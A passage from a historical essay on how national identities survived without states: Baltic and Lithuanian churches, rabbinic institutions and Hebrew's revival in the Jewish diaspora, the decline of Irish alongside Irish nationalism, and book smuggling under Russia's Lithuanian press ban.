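Estonia and Latvia regained independence without much help from their main churches. Both countries were largely Lutheran, apart from Catholic eastern Latvia, but for centuries German landlords had chosen the pastors, many of whom were German. Estonians and Latvians took over the leadership after 1918, but had little time to make the churches their own. Many pastors fled in 1944, and the Soviet authorities taxed and harassed the parishes that remained. The Lutheran share in Estonia fell from nearly four in five people in the 1934 census to about one in seven adults in 2000, partly because many Russian speakers had moved there. Some Latvian pastors joined the protests of the late 1980s, but Estonians and Latvians had mostly kept their national feeling alive by other means. In Catholic Lithuania, by contrast, priests played a central part, and believers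 recorded arrests in the underground *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*.

A difference of religion between rulers and ruled clearly helps a church keep a nationality alive, as in Ireland and Prussian Poland. Masuria's Lutheran Poles, who shared their rulers' church, became loyal Germans. But such a difference isn't essential. Under Austria's Catholic emperor, more than 12,000 peasants came to Kraków in 1883 to celebrate the Polish king who had saved Vienna from the Ottomans two centuries earlier. Bartkowski points out that Austria could hardly object, even though the speeches were about Poland's past greatness.

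It seems to matter more whether the parish clergy come from the same people as their congregation, speak its language and depend on its money. Irish and Polish priests mostly did, whereas Baltic pastors had long depended on German landlords. Even then, a church may not support a claim to self-rule until the government threatens something the clergy care about for religious reasons. If Bismarck had left the Church's schools, seminaries and Polish catechism alone, Ledóchowski might have kept his priests out of the nationalists' libraries.

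## Text, law and ritual in the Jewish diaspora

The Ukrainian Greek Catholics lost their bishops in 1945 and struggled to train new priests. Jews lost more in 70 CE, when Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, the centre of their worship, where their priests offered sacrifices. Over the following centuries, scholars known as rabbis replaced Temple worship with practices Jews could follow anywhere.

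In the best-known story about this change, the scholar Yohanan ben Zakkai escapes from besieged Jerusalem and meets Vespasian, the Roman general about to become emperor. When Vespasian offers him a favour, he replies "Give me Yavne and its Sages", according to the Talmud text on Sefaria. Yavne was a small town near the coast. The same passage includes a complaint that he should have asked Vespasian to spare Jerusalem. The story is probably a legend, but the rabbis did regroup at Yavne.

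Some Jews already said fixed prayers before 70. COJS's *Jewish Liturgy* describes how the rabbis at Yavne settled the list of blessings in the main prayer, the Amidah, and the times for saying it. Later rabbis linked these times to the daily sacrifices. Posen Library's *Rabbinic Communal Prayer (Tefillah) in Early Judaism* explains that the prayers were a kind of substitute offering until the Temple could be rebuilt. A full service needed only ten men, so a dozen families could worship without a priest.

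Around 200 CE, Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi compiled the Mishnah, a collection of laws that scholars had passed on by word of mouth. Scholars in Palestine and Babylonia (now Iraq) spent the next three centuries discussing it, and their debates became the two Talmuds. A large part of the Mishnah concerns sacrifices, so students went on learning how to run the Temple after it had been destroyed.

The rabbis also made study a duty of every man and told fathers to teach their sons, but ordinary people were slow to follow. Hezser (2023) argues in *The Hebrew Bible in Ancient Jewish Education* that Roman Palestine never had an organized Jewish school system and that only a few wealthy rabbis owned scrolls. Most Jews learned customs from their families and heard the Torah, the first five books of the Bible, read aloud. A village could manage with very few readers as long as it always had some.

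### What held the communities together

A scribe copying a Torah scroll must work from another written copy, even if he knows the text by heart. One wrong letter out of 304,805 makes the scroll unfit for public reading until someone corrects it. From about the seventh century, scholars called Masoretes added vowel signs and marginal notes that helped copyists catch mistakes. The rules seem to have worked, since Yemenite scrolls differ from those of most other communities in only nine letters, none of which changes the meaning.

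Jewish rituals also recalled exile and expressed hope of return. On the Ninth of Av, Jews fasted to mourn the destruction of the Temple. At Passover they retold the escape from Egypt, and many ended the meal with the words "next year in Jerusalem". The daily prayers asked God to gather the exiles. Children could learn all this at home long before they could read history.

For the holidays to fall on the same days everywhere, communities needed a common calendar. A court in Palestine had once sent messengers to announce each month after witnesses saw the new moon, but a calculated calendar gradually made the messengers unnecessary. Communities still did not always agree on dates. In 922, after scholars in Palestine and Babylonia quarreled over the calendar, some communities celebrated Passover two days before others.

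Muslim and Christian rulers usually let Jews run their own courts. Rulers found it convenient to demand a single sum in tax from a community and let its leaders divide the bill. The leaders also raised money for teachers and the poor. The economists Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein note in *Farmers to Merchants* (2007) that rabbis even had to decide whether unmarried residents without children should help pay the teacher. Anyone who defied a Jewish court risked excommunication, and neighbours might then refuse to trade with them. Jews thus gained practice in governing themselves, but only as long as the ruler allowed it.

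Jewish law does not recognize marriage to a non-Jew who has not converted, and it counts the child of a Jewish mother as a Jew. Most Jewish children therefore had two parents who could pass on the same traditions. Jewish law was only part of the reason, because Christian and Muslim authorities also restricted mixed marriages. A Roman law of 388 treated marriage between a Jew and a Christian as adultery.

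### A question from Kairouan

Communities thousands of kilometres apart also needed a way to settle questions of law. They wrote to respected scholars, whose replies became known as responsa. According to Botticini and Eckstein, students and literate farmers gathered at the Babylonian academies in March and August, when there was little farm work. In the March session, scholars discussed the questions from abroad, and Jewish merchants carried the answers back.

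In the late tenth century, Jacob ben Nissim, a scholar in Kairouan in what is now Tunisia, asked Sherira ben Hanina how the Mishnah and Talmud had come to be written. Sherira headed the academy of Pumbedita, which had by then moved to Baghdad. Jacob may have needed an answer for the Karaites, Jews who rejected the rabbis' traditions as human inventions. In 987 Sherira replied with a history of the sages, generation by generation, down to his own time.

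Sherira's letter travelled more than 3,000 kilometres, and copyists reproduced it in two main versions. His academy lost its importance after his son died in 1038, but a printer in Constantinople published the letter in 1566, and historians still use it to date the Babylonian rabbis.

Other responsa changed daily practice. About a century before Sherira's letter, Amram, the head of another academy, answered a request from Spain by setting out the prayers for the whole year. His reply became a model for later prayer books.

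Nobody could force a distant community to accept a ruling, and customs drifted apart. German and Spanish Jews came to pronounce Hebrew differently and follow different rules about Passover food. But they kept studying the same Talmud, and a scholar from one community could usually follow an argument from another.

### Many copies, many readers

French authorities burned about 24 cartloads of manuscripts of the Talmud and related works in Paris in the early 1240s. In 1553 the Church burned Talmuds in Rome and then in other Italian cities. Only one nearly complete medieval manuscript of the Babylonian Talmud survives, dated 1342. But the text was never close to disappearing, because Jews elsewhere had their own copies.

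Suppose that each of 20 communities has one copy of a text, with a 90% chance of losing it within a century. The chance that all 20 lose theirs is about 12%. With 200 communities, it is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the losses are independent, which was roughly true when Jews lived under many rulers who were often at war with one another, but would not be if one government ruled them all.

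Copies are also of little use without readers. Talmud study in France declined after the burnings in Paris, even though French scholars still remembered much of the Talmud and could get books from elsewhere.

### Whom compulsory schooling kept and lost

Botticini and Eckstein argue that the duty to educate sons kept some families Jewish and drove others away. They start from these estimates of the Jewish population:

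| Year | Jews (millions) | Share of total population in the regions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 4.5–5 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 3.8–4 | 6.8% |
| 150 | 2.8–3 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.8–2 | 3.3% |
| 550 | 1.2–1.5 | 2.8% |
| 750 | 1–1.2 | 2.1% |

War explains part of the fall. They estimate that about 1.1 million Jews died in the two great revolts in Palestine, and up to 200,000 more when Rome put down a revolt in Egypt. But they think 30 to 60% of the decline, depending on the region, came from voluntary conversion, mainly to Christianity.

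Schooling was expensive for a farmer. In Palestine a book cost about 200 denarii, at least four months' pay for a farm worker, and a boy could not earn money in the fields while he was at school. Learning to read did not increase the harvest either. From around 200 CE, rabbis also used the term *am ha-aretz* ("people of the land") as an insult for a man who did not teach his sons the Torah.

In the model, a father has three choices. Let w be his income after tax, γ the cost of basic schooling, x his attachment to Judaism and e his own education. In simplified form, his well-being is:

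- log(w − γ) + x(1 + e) if he educates his son
- log w − ε if he remains Jewish without educating him, where ε is the shame his neighbours inflict
- log w − πx if he converts, where πx is the pain of leaving

A father who decides against school then compares the shame of staying with the pain of leaving. In this model, he would have no reason to convert if his neighbours did not shame him. Educated fathers get more satisfaction from educated sons, so learning builds up in some families while others drop out in each generation.

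On this account, Judaism would eventually have disappeared among poor farmers. It survived because cities grew rapidly under the Abbasid caliphs in the eighth and ninth centuries, which let literate Jews become merchants, doctors and craftsmen. Schooling now paid for itself, and the Jewish population stopped shrinking.

The starting population figure is very uncertain. *The Chosen Few*, Botticini and Eckstein's 2012 book, raises it to 5–5.5 million, but also cites estimates as low as 2–2.5 million and as high as 8 million. With the lowest estimate, the population only roughly halved by 750, instead of falling by more than three quarters, leaving much less for conversion to explain. The article's estimates for Syria and Asia Minor consist of words such as "many" and "few". Its figures for Palestine don't quite add up either. It says that the 1–1.3 million people whose disappearance it leaves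 unexplained make up 30 to 40% of the fall there, but they would be about half.

The timing is also a problem, because about half of the decline in the table came before 150, when the rabbis had not yet begun to enforce the norm. If Hezser is right that few children went to school even later, school costs can hardly have driven away millions. Botticini and Eckstein answer such doubts by citing the remains of village synagogues and the Talmud's many rulings on teachers, but a synagogue where people listened to the Torah doesn't prove that their sons could read it.

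Facchini, in *The Return of the Grand Narrative*, points out that many Jews already lived in cities such as Rome and Alexandria, and that Christianity spread first in large cities. A theory about farmers may therefore miss many converts. She also wants a comparison with groups such as Armenians, who worked in similar trades. Koyama, in *Preindustrial Cliometrics*, is more favourable and thinks the theory can explain the decline.

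Babylonia provides the best evidence for conversion. The population there grew by more than 60% between the first and eighth centuries, while the number of Jews fell from 1–1.2 million in 300 to 0.7–0.9 million in 750, without any major massacre. But people may have converted because of preaching, marriage or pressure from neighbours, regardless of what schooling cost. Compulsory study probably strengthened the families that stayed, though nobody knows how many others it drove away.

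### Forced baptism and isolation

In 1391, mobs attacked Jewish communities in Spain, and tens of thousands of Jews accepted baptism. The Inquisition later hunted for converts who still practised Judaism. In 1492 the Spanish monarchs expelled the Jews who remained, and in 1497 the king of Portugal forced almost all the Jews there to convert.

Some converts became crypto-Jews, who lived as Catholics in public and kept Jewish customs at home. They had no rabbis and soon had almost no Hebrew books. Mothers and grandmothers taught prayers in Portuguese, and families lit Sabbath candles out of their neighbours' sight. In 1917 Samuel Schwarz, a Jewish mining engineer from Poland, met such families in the Portuguese town of Belmonte. The women doubted he was Jewish until he recited a Hebrew prayer and they recognized the word *Adonai* ("Lord"), almost the only Hebrew they still knew. Their tradition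 had lasted 420 years, but most descendants of other converts had long since become ordinary Catholics.

Converts who escaped could recover much more. From the 1590s, Portuguese merchants who had grown up as Catholics settled in Amsterdam and brought in rabbis to teach them Judaism. Their families had preserved little of it, but Jewish communities elsewhere still had the books and people who could explain them.

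The Jews of Kaifeng in central China had no such help nearby. They built a synagogue in 1163, and Chinese rulers mostly left them alone. Ambitious sons studied the Chinese classics for the civil service examinations, and those who passed took posts far from home. Families intermarried with their Chinese neighbours, and the community lost contact with Jews elsewhere. The last rabbi died in the early nineteenth century. When agents of a Christian missionary society visited in 1850 and 1851, they found nobody who could read Hebrew and bought six of the community's Torah scrolls. Some families still remember their Jewish ancestry.

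### Did equality dissolve communities faster?

France gave all its Jews equal citizenship in 1791. Austria-Hungary followed in 1867 and Germany by 1871. In return, Jews gave up most of their communal courts and powers of taxation. They could now ignore their rabbi and still have work, legal help and friends.

Many Jews in the German states converted before they had full equality. Of the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn's six children who reached adulthood, four became Christians. Baptism opened careers that were still closed to Jews, so they had a strong incentive to leave Judaism while equality was only partial. Full equality reduced that incentive but made mixed marriages easier. In the United States, about six in ten Jews who married in the 2010s had a non-Jewish spouse, compared with fewer than one in five of those who married before 1980. Many children of these marriages still grow up as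 Jews. Almost all Orthodox Jews marry other Jews.

Whether equality worked faster than persecution depends on the kind of persecution. Portugal ended open Jewish life in one year, and Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, two thirds of those in Europe. Assimilation under equal laws took several generations, but it probably drew away more people than the ordinary discrimination of earlier centuries, when leaving meant abandoning one's family for a society that might still distrust a convert. It also provoked less resistance, which is consistent with Fouka's work on schools.

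These losses were hard to see for a long time because the total number of Jews was growing, from about 2.5 million in 1800 to more than 16 million in 1939. The growth came mainly from large families in eastern Europe, where Jews in the Russian Empire had no legal equality until 1917.

### From prayer to politics

For most of this history, Jews expected God to bring them back to the land of Israel. Small groups moved there to pray and study, but many rabbis read a passage in the Talmud as forbidding a mass return before the Messiah came. In 1665 many Jews believed that Sabbatai Zevi was the Messiah, and some sold their belongings to prepare for the journey to Israel. Zevi converted to Islam the next year when the Ottoman authorities threatened to kill him.

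The idea that Jews should organize the return themselves spread only in the nineteenth century. In an 1862 book, Zvi Hirsch Kalischer, a rabbi in Prussian Poland, argued for farming settlements in Palestine. He told Jews to learn from the Poles, Italians and Hungarians, who were giving their lives for their countries. Riots against Jews in Russia in 1881 persuaded others that equality would never come or would not protect them. Theodor Herzl, a journalist from Vienna, proposed a Jewish state in 1896, and the first Zionist Congress met in Basel the following year.

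Many religious Jews thought Zionism was blasphemous, while many liberal Jews feared that it would make them look disloyal. Reform congregations had already removed prayers for the return to Zion from their services. Between 1881 and 1914, about two million Jews left eastern Europe, but most went to the United States and only tens of thousands to Palestine. The prayers had kept the idea of return alive, but European nationalism and persecution did more to turn it into a political programme.

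### Hebrew becomes a mother tongue

Jews had stopped speaking Hebrew at home by about the third century. They still used it to pray, write letters and argue about law, and by the nineteenth century they were publishing Hebrew newspapers and novels. Unlike most languages without native speakers, Hebrew had many thousands of competent readers.

Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, a writer from the Russian Empire, moved to Palestine in 1881 and insisted on speaking only Hebrew with his family. His son, born in 1882, is often called the first native speaker of Hebrew in modern times. Schools had a much greater effect than this one household. In 1886 a school in the farming settlement of Rishon LeZion began teaching in Hebrew, and Hebrew kindergartens followed from 1898. Children learned the language from teachers (oblique transmission), spoke it with one another and later raised their own children in it (vertical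 transmission).

A count during the First World War found that about 34,000 of Palestine's 85,000 Jews used Hebrew as their main language. In 1922 Hebrew became an official language under British rule, alongside English and Arabic. By 1948 about three quarters of the roughly 650,000 Jews in the new state of Israel mainly spoke Hebrew. Today about nine million people speak it, more than half of them as native speakers.

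The settlers came from many countries and needed a common language, which gave Hebrew an advantage that Irish or Livonian did not have. Zionist activists promoting Hebrew discouraged Yiddish, the everyday language of most eastern European Jews, and sometimes broke up Yiddish events. Modern Hebrew took much of its sound and some of its grammar from Yiddish and other European languages, so linguists disagree about how far it is a revival of the ancient language.

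### Disputes over ancestry and land

The Israeli historian Shlomo Sand argued in *The Invention of the Jewish People* (2008) that few modern Jews descend from the people of ancient Israel. In his view, Rome never exiled the whole population, and most later Jews descended from converts. Balter (2010), in a news report for *Science*, compared this claim with two new genetic studies, which found that many Jewish groups share Middle Eastern ancestry but also have ancestors from the places where they later lived. Historians such as Israel Bartal objected that scholars had never hidden the conversions or believed that Rome expelled everyone.

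Genes cannot settle who belongs to a people. Weitzman, a scholar of ancient Judaism, notes that people once expected archaeology to provide objective answers about Jewish origins, until archaeologists realized their field was less objective than they had assumed. Doron Behar, who led one of the studies, told Balter that there is no "metaphysical" difference between a convert and someone born Jewish. Converts can pass on a language, a law and a hope of return as well as anyone else. Some Palestinians today are probably descended from Jews who became Christians in ancient Palestine. David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, argued in 1918 that the country's Arab peasants were largely of Jewish descent.

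Palestinians reject the claim that ancient Jewish ties to Palestine could override the rights of the people living there. When Britain promised to support a Jewish national home in Palestine in 1917, about nine tenths of the inhabitants were Arabs, and Britain had not consulted them. More than 700,000 Palestinians fled or were driven out during the war that accompanied Israel's creation, and Israel did not let most of them return. Many families kept the keys to their houses and passed them on to grandchildren who have never seen those houses.

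## How Ireland lost its language and kept its nationality

Jews brought Hebrew back into their homes after many centuries, but Irish families mostly stopped speaking Irish at home in the same century that their national movement won mass support. In 1800 perhaps half of Ireland's people spoke Irish. By 1922 fewer than one in five people in the new Irish state could speak it, and the campaign for self-rule had taken place mainly in English.

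### Counting Irish speakers

No census asked about Irish before 1851, so earlier figures are estimates. *The Great Famine in Ireland* (2014) cites the economist Cormac Ó Gráda, who estimates that 3 to 3.5 million of Ireland's more than 8 million people spoke Irish just before the Famine began in 1845. This was probably the highest number ever, because the population had grown so fast, but the share of people who spoke Irish was already falling.

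Garret FitzGerald, an economist and former prime minister of Ireland, used the ages of Irish speakers to estimate how many people in earlier generations had grown up with the language. He relied mostly on the 1881 census, according to *The Decline of the Irish Language in North Tipperary* (2021). If a quarter of people in their forties spoke Irish in 1881, at least a quarter of children born around 1840 had probably learned it. He estimated that about 45% of those born in the 1770s grew up with Irish, compared with 28% of those born in the 1830s and 13% of those born in the 1860s. These figures imply a retention rate of just over 80% a generation before the 1830s and just over 50% afterwards. The later rate partly reflects deaths and emigration during the Famine, so it exaggerates how many parents changed language.

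The table's figures for 1861 to 1926 come from DBnomics' *Percentage of Irish Speakers of all Ages*. They cover only the 26 counties that left the United Kingdom, so they are not directly comparable with the 1851 total.

| Year | Area | People able to speak Irish | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | All Ireland | 1,524,286 | 23% |
| 1861 | 26 counties | 1,077,087 | 24.5% |
| 1871 | 26 counties | 804,547 | 19.8% |
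| 1881 | 26 counties | 924,781 | 23.9% |
| 1891 | 26 counties | 664,387 | 19.2% |
| 1901 | 26 counties | 619,710 | 19.2% |
| 1911 | 26 counties | 553,717 | 17.6% |
| 1926 | 26 counties | 543,511 | 18.3% |
| 2022 | 26 counties, aged 3 and over | 1,873,997 | 40% |

The census form almost certainly caused the rise in 1881. *The Irish Language Attitudes Survey 2025* (Flynn and Ó Murchadha, 2026) notes that the language question was in a footnote until 1871, and many census takers may have missed it. Some people also hid their Irish out of shame, or because they distrusted the government's reasons for asking.

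The 2022 figure mainly counts people who learned Irish at school. Only 71,968 people, about 1.5% of the population, spoke it daily outside the education system, according to *Irish Language and the Gaeltacht*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Almost 473,000 of those who could speak it never did. Two thirds of people aged 6 to 19 said they could speak Irish, compared with 30% of those in their early thirties.

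In Flynn and Ó Murchadha's survey of 1,000 adults in the Republic in summer 2025, 49% had at least basic fluency, down from 57% in 2013, but 9% said they spoke Irish daily, up from 6%. That 9% is about six times the census figure, perhaps because it could include teachers who use Irish only in class and people who say a few words to a child. People may also give more flattering answers to an interviewer than on a form, a problem The Journal reports for similar surveys in Wales.

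### Why families changed language

The historian Niall Ó Ciosáin argues in *The Queen's English* (Dublin Review of Books, 2020) that the need to buy and sell does not fully explain why people took up English, though it is a common explanation. Before the Famine, most families grew their own food and made an important sale only once or twice a year. The countryside around Waterford and Cork, the biggest food-exporting ports after Dublin, remained strongly Irish-speaking well into the nineteenth century. Traders there might have found it easier to learn Irish, but contracts and banknotes had to be in English to be valid, and the courts enforced them in English.

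Ordinary people also dealt with the state far more often. After Catholics regained the vote in 1793, the electorate of County Galway grew from 700 to 13,000 in twenty years, and most of the new voters spoke Irish. The government set up cheap local courts in the 1820s. By one estimate, a quarter of families in County Mayo were involved in a case in 1839.

These courts used interpreters, but historians disagree about how much this helped. Nicholas Wolf emphasizes that Irish speakers made the courts adapt to them. Mary Phelan finds that witnesses who knew a little English but insisted on using Irish could lose their expenses, and that courts threatened some with jail. The police could treat Irish speakers worse than the courts did. In Donegal in the 1830s, a chief constable read the Riot Act to a crowd that knew no English, then ordered his men to fire.

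Such treatment can't be the whole explanation, because Welsh speakers had to provide their own interpreters and Welsh did much better. In *Gaelic and Catholic?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2015), Ó Ciosáin points out that Irish had four times as many speakers as Welsh in 1800. Yet up to 10,000 books were published in Welsh during the nineteenth century, along with dozens of periodicals, many edited by clergymen, while Irish had very few books and no lasting newspaper. Catholic clergy in Ireland came to distrust printed Irish when Protestant missionaries began distributing Bibles in the language. Catholic priests in Brittany faced similar missionaries but responded with their own books in Breton. The Irish Church therefore helped preserve the nation but did little for its language. Welsh speakers could also find work in the coalfields without leaving Wales.

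Many Irish parents paid for English lessons before the state offered any. They sent their children to hedge schools, private schools named for the outdoor lessons held when Catholics could not legally teach. By the 1820s there were thousands of these schools, usually in cabins or barns, and they often taught in English because parents wanted it. *Mind Your Language* (Fernihough, Colvin and McLaughlin, 2024) uses individual records from the 1901 census to link the education of a community's elders to the language that younger people spoke. Because the elders had learned to read in private schools, the study interprets this link as evidence of demand for English. Parents wanted English partly because the state did its business only in that language.

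The National Schools, which the government established in 1831, left Irish out even where children spoke nothing else. They can't have started the shift to English, because it was already speeding up in the three decades before that, according to the historian Gearóid Ó Tuathaigh, whose book Ó Drisceoil reviews in *I mBéal an Bháis*. But the new schools brought English to families who could not afford a hedge school.

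Some children wore a tally stick on a string around their neck. An adult cut a notch in it whenever the child spoke Irish, and the schoolmaster later punished the child for the notches. In 1852 the surgeon William Wilde described seeing a man notch the stick of his son, who was about eight. The man said he loved Irish, but his children needed an education and the National School did not teach Irish. No official rule required the stick. Most of the evidence for it comes from memoirs and folklore, so nobody knows how common it was.

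The Famine killed about a million people and drove at least another million abroad. It hit poor labourers and smallholders hardest, and many of them spoke Irish. *The Great Famine in Ireland* subtracts the 1851 census total from the lowest estimate for 1841 and concludes that at least 1.5 million native speakers died or emigrated in a decade. This figure is probably too high, because it would make Irish speakers nearly all of the roughly 1.6 million fall in Ireland's population, and because the 1851 census missed many speakers still living there.

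The Famine did further damage by linking Irish with poverty and making emigration normal. Parents who expected their children to end up in Boston or Liverpool had a strong reason to raise them in English. *The Language in Munster* reports that the number of Irish speakers in County Cork fell from 195,457 in 1861 to 77,205 in 1911, long after the Famine had ended.

Direct coercion probably mattered less than the rewards for knowing English. The government did not punish nineteenth-century families for speaking Irish at home, but conquest had left English as the only language that gave them access to the courts, most good jobs and America. In the language-death equation, a language with such low status declines even if half the population speaks it. The shift to English also provoked little of the backlash that Bismarck met in Poland, perhaps because a child could learn English and remain Catholic.

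### Nationality in English

Religion and land still separated most Irish people from their rulers. By the early eighteenth century, Protestants owned about 85% of the land, and many Catholic tenants believed that their landlords' ancestors had stolen it from their own. This made land a much more useful grievance for nationalists in Ireland, where landlords usually supported British rule, than in Poland, where they were often Poles who wanted the old state back.

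Michael Davitt was four when a landlord evicted his Irish-speaking family in Mayo. They moved to the north of England, where he lost an arm in a cotton mill at eleven. In 1879 he helped found the Land League, which organized tenants to demand lower rents and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. Its president, Charles Stewart Parnell, soon also led the Irish party in the British parliament, so the same organizers could campaign for land and self-rule together, which they did mainly in English.

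People also retold the history of the Famine in English. The journalist John Mitchel accepted that God had sent the potato blight, but wrote that "the English created the Famine". Most historians reject the idea that Britain set out to starve Ireland, though many blame its government for stopping relief too early and letting food exports continue. Mitchel's simpler version spread widely in Ireland and America.

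*The Nation*, a weekly newspaper founded in 1842, printed new ballads about old rebellions, and people who could not read heard them sung or read aloud. One of its founders, Thomas Davis, wrote in English that a people without its own language was "only half a nation". Daniel O'Connell, who led the campaign for Catholic emancipation, grew up speaking Irish but was "sufficiently utilitarian not to regret its gradual abandonment". Campaigners still used Irish when they had to. Language Hat's *Reports of the Death of Irish Have Been Exaggerated* quotes an 1838 newspaper account of a Galway priest who moved a crowd with a long speech in Irish.

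Sport reached people who had no interest in newspapers. The Gaelic Athletic Association, founded in 1884, organized hurling and Gaelic football through parish clubs, and for decades it barred members from playing "foreign" games such as rugby and soccer. Playing on Sundays let people show they were Irish even if they didn't speak the language.

In 1932 a writer in a Jesuit journal, probably the historian John Ryan, claimed that Catholic emancipation might never have come if its supporters had not argued for it in English. Wales is a counterexample, since campaigners there fought the state church largely in Welsh. English was harder to replace overseas. By 1890 about two in five living people born in Ireland had moved abroad, mostly to English-speaking countries. A New York newspaper could print a Dublin speech without translation, and Irish Americans could send back advice as well as money.

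### The Gaelic League

Douglas Hyde, a Protestant clergyman's son, learned Irish from his neighbours in County Roscommon. In his November 1892 Dublin lecture, *The Necessity for De-Anglicising Ireland*, he pointed out that Irish people claimed to hate England while copying its books, clothes and names. He thought they had stopped being Irish without becoming English, and so were throwing away their best argument for being a separate nation. He urged them to speak Irish, restore Irish names, and keep up their own music and games. He appealed to unionists too, because he thought the language belonged to everyone in Ireland.

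In 1893 Hyde, the historian Eoin MacNeill and others founded the Gaelic League. It sent out travelling teachers and ran evening classes that men and women could attend together. By 1904 it had nearly 600 branches. Many members were clerks and teachers in the towns who had grown up speaking English.

The League also expanded the teaching of Irish in schools. Irish had entered the National Schools in 1878 only as an extra subject for older pupils after hours (Ó Murchadha 2024, in *Perspectives on the Irish Language in Education*). The League won it a place in the ordinary school day, and then a bilingual programme in 1904 for districts where many people still spoke it. The bishops did not support the League's campaign to make Irish compulsory for entry to the new National University. Michael O'Hickey, the professor of Irish at the Maynooth seminary, criticized them for this and lost his post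 in 1909.

Hyde wanted the League to stay out of politics, and he resigned as president in 1915 after members voted to make a free Ireland one of its aims. The next year Patrick Pearse, a former editor of its newspaper, led the Easter Rising in Dublin. Most of the seven men who signed the rebels' proclamation had belonged to the League, though the text is in English apart from the heading. They could have plotted without Irish, but the Irish classes gave them a reason to see Ireland as a separate nation and a place to meet others who agreed. The League doesn't fully explain the Rising, since James Connolly, one of the seven, came from the labour movement, and many League members never joined a rebellion.

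### Many learners, few home speakers

After 1922 the new state tried to revive Irish mainly through schools. It made Irish the language of infant classes and required all schools to teach Irish, or teach in it, for at least an hour a day. From 1928, pupils had to pass Irish to get a Leaving Certificate, the main school-leaving qualification. The number of primary schools teaching in Irish grew from 228 in 1931 to 704 in 1939. But many teachers knew too little Irish, and by the late 1940s their union was questioning the policy. Governments gradually weakened it, and dropped the pass requirement in 1973. Parents then led a revival of Irish-medium schools, but these are still fewer than 8% of primary schools.

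Most children thus learned Irish from teachers and had few people to speak it with after class. In the 2025 survey, 9% of adults in the Republic who had studied Irish only as a subject in primary school spoke it daily, compared with 45% of those who had learned every subject in Irish. Parents who choose an Irish-medium school probably care more about the language to begin with, so the difference isn't all due to the school. Among adults who had grown up hearing Irish every day at home, 38% spoke it daily, compared with 4% of those who had never heard it there.

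In the Gaeltacht, the mostly western districts where Irish remained a community language, poverty drove young people to emigrate. The state did not create a department for these areas until 1956. In the 2022 census, 20,261 of the Gaeltacht's 106,220 inhabitants spoke Irish daily outside school. Flynn and Ó Murchadha cite an analysis of that census that found only 1,751 homes there where Irish was probably a main language.

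Some writers put most of the blame on the state. The Irish Times' *The Irish-Language Community by Pádraig Breandán Ó Laighin* (2026) reviews a book that especially blames T.K. Whitaker, a senior civil servant who helped open up Ireland's economy in the late 1950s, for harming the revival. Better policy might well have kept more Gaeltacht families speaking Irish, but changing the language spoken in Dublin homes would have been difficult. Unlike the Jewish settlers in Palestine, nearly all Irish families in 1922 already had a common language.

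### Does a nation need its own language?

Ireland's independence is strong evidence that a claim to self-rule can outlive a language. Wales also suggests that language and the demand for independence need not go together, since about half its people spoke Welsh in 1901 but few of them wanted an independent state. Within Ireland, some of the heaviest fighting of 1919–1921 took place in Dublin, Cork and Tipperary, where most people spoke English. There was much less fighting in Irish-speaking Connemara, though it was also poor and remote.

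Religion and a quarrel over land also set the Irish apart from their rulers, so a people with only its language to distinguish it would be in greater danger if it lost that language. The language may have helped preserve Irish nationality even where it was no longer spoken, because the League's learners could point to it as proof that they belonged to a different nation. In the 2025 survey, 48% of people in the Republic said that speaking Irish was very or fairly important to being truly Irish, and 48% said it was not very or not at all important.

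Political success also makes it easy to overlook how much disappeared. Ireland had lost a great deal by 1922 by Hyde's standards, though little that mattered by O'Connell's. In most of Leinster, the eastern province, Irish had died out before anyone could record how people spoke it. Most Irish people today can't read the poems and stories that their ancestors copied by hand. Even specialists neglected them. Ó Ciosáin notes that a major 1991 anthology of Irish literature had sections on writing in Irish before 1800 and after 1900 but none on the century between.

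Some families lost even the memory of having spoken Irish. According to gaeilge.ca's *Na Gaeil san Áit Ró-Fhuar*, many Irish-Canadian children grew up not knowing what language their older relatives spoke to one another.

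## Smuggled books and underground publishing

Irish speakers had few printed books in the nineteenth century, although printing in Irish was legal. Russia outlawed most printing in Lithuanian in the 1860s, and over the next forty years Lithuanians printed far more titles than they had before.

### The Lithuanian press ban

Russia banned the Latin alphabet for Lithuanian but not the language itself. In 1864 the governor-general, Mikhail Muravyov, ordered that school primers use Cyrillic, the Russian alphabet. The next year his successor banned all Lithuanian books in the Latin alphabet, including imports.

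Historians disagree about whether officials wanted to turn Lithuanians into Russians or mainly to separate them from the Poles. *Russification and the Lithuanians, 1863-1905* finds that officials considered the Poles the greater danger and expected Lithuanian peasant culture to die out even without coercion. Merkys (2005), in *Lietuvių draudžiamosios spaudos ir tautinės tapatybės sąsajos*, rejects the milder interpretation. He doubts that the new primers could have taught anyone to read Lithuanian, since hardly any of the Russian teachers knew the language.

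The Cyrillic books failed. Łossowski (2003), in *Russian Authorities' Policy towards National Minorities*, counts only 58 titles in forty years. Peasants associated Latin letters with Catholicism and suspected that a Cyrillic prayer book was meant to make them Orthodox. Parents refused the books, children destroyed free copies, and 14,000 lay unused in school stores in Kaunas. Some people bought them, but only to show inspectors their loyalty.

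Lithuanians instead read books from East Prussia, where a Lithuanian minority already had its own printers. Łossowski gives a total of 1,480 titles printed abroad during the ban, while Merkys gives 2,687 for Prussia alone, about 2,000 of them meant for readers in Russia. Prussian presses produced 3.7 million copies between 1866 and 1896. According to Stražas (1996) in *Lithuania 1863-1893*, this printing suited Germany once Bismarck turned against Russia in 1878. Meanwhile, Germany was removing Lithuanian from its own schools, and in 1895 it ignored a petition from 27,775 people to bring back Lithuanian schools.

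Bishop Motiejus Valančius set up the first smuggling network in 1867. He paid for the printing, and priests near the border took in the deliveries. The police broke up the network three years later with Prussian help, but others replaced it. Most later smugglers were peasants, and some smugglers worked purely for the money. A society in the village of Garšviai hired people who lived near the border to carry the books across, then collected the parcels and delivered them to subscribers. Carriers preferred dark, rainy nights and avoided fresh snow, which showed their footprints. Smugglers also hid books in carts with false bottoms and in coffins.

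Merkys identified 2,854 people whom the authorities caught. Another count of about 3,000 includes 1,359 who merely owned banned books. Punishments ranged from fines to prison and exile, and around 150 smugglers went to Siberia. Officials seized 196,259 copies between 1891 and 1903, or about 15,000 a year. Prussian presses had averaged almost 120,000 copies a year up to 1896, so if half of these were for readers in Russia, the police seized about a quarter. Other estimates put the share at a third. A smuggler could probably cover such losses by charging a little more for the remaining books.

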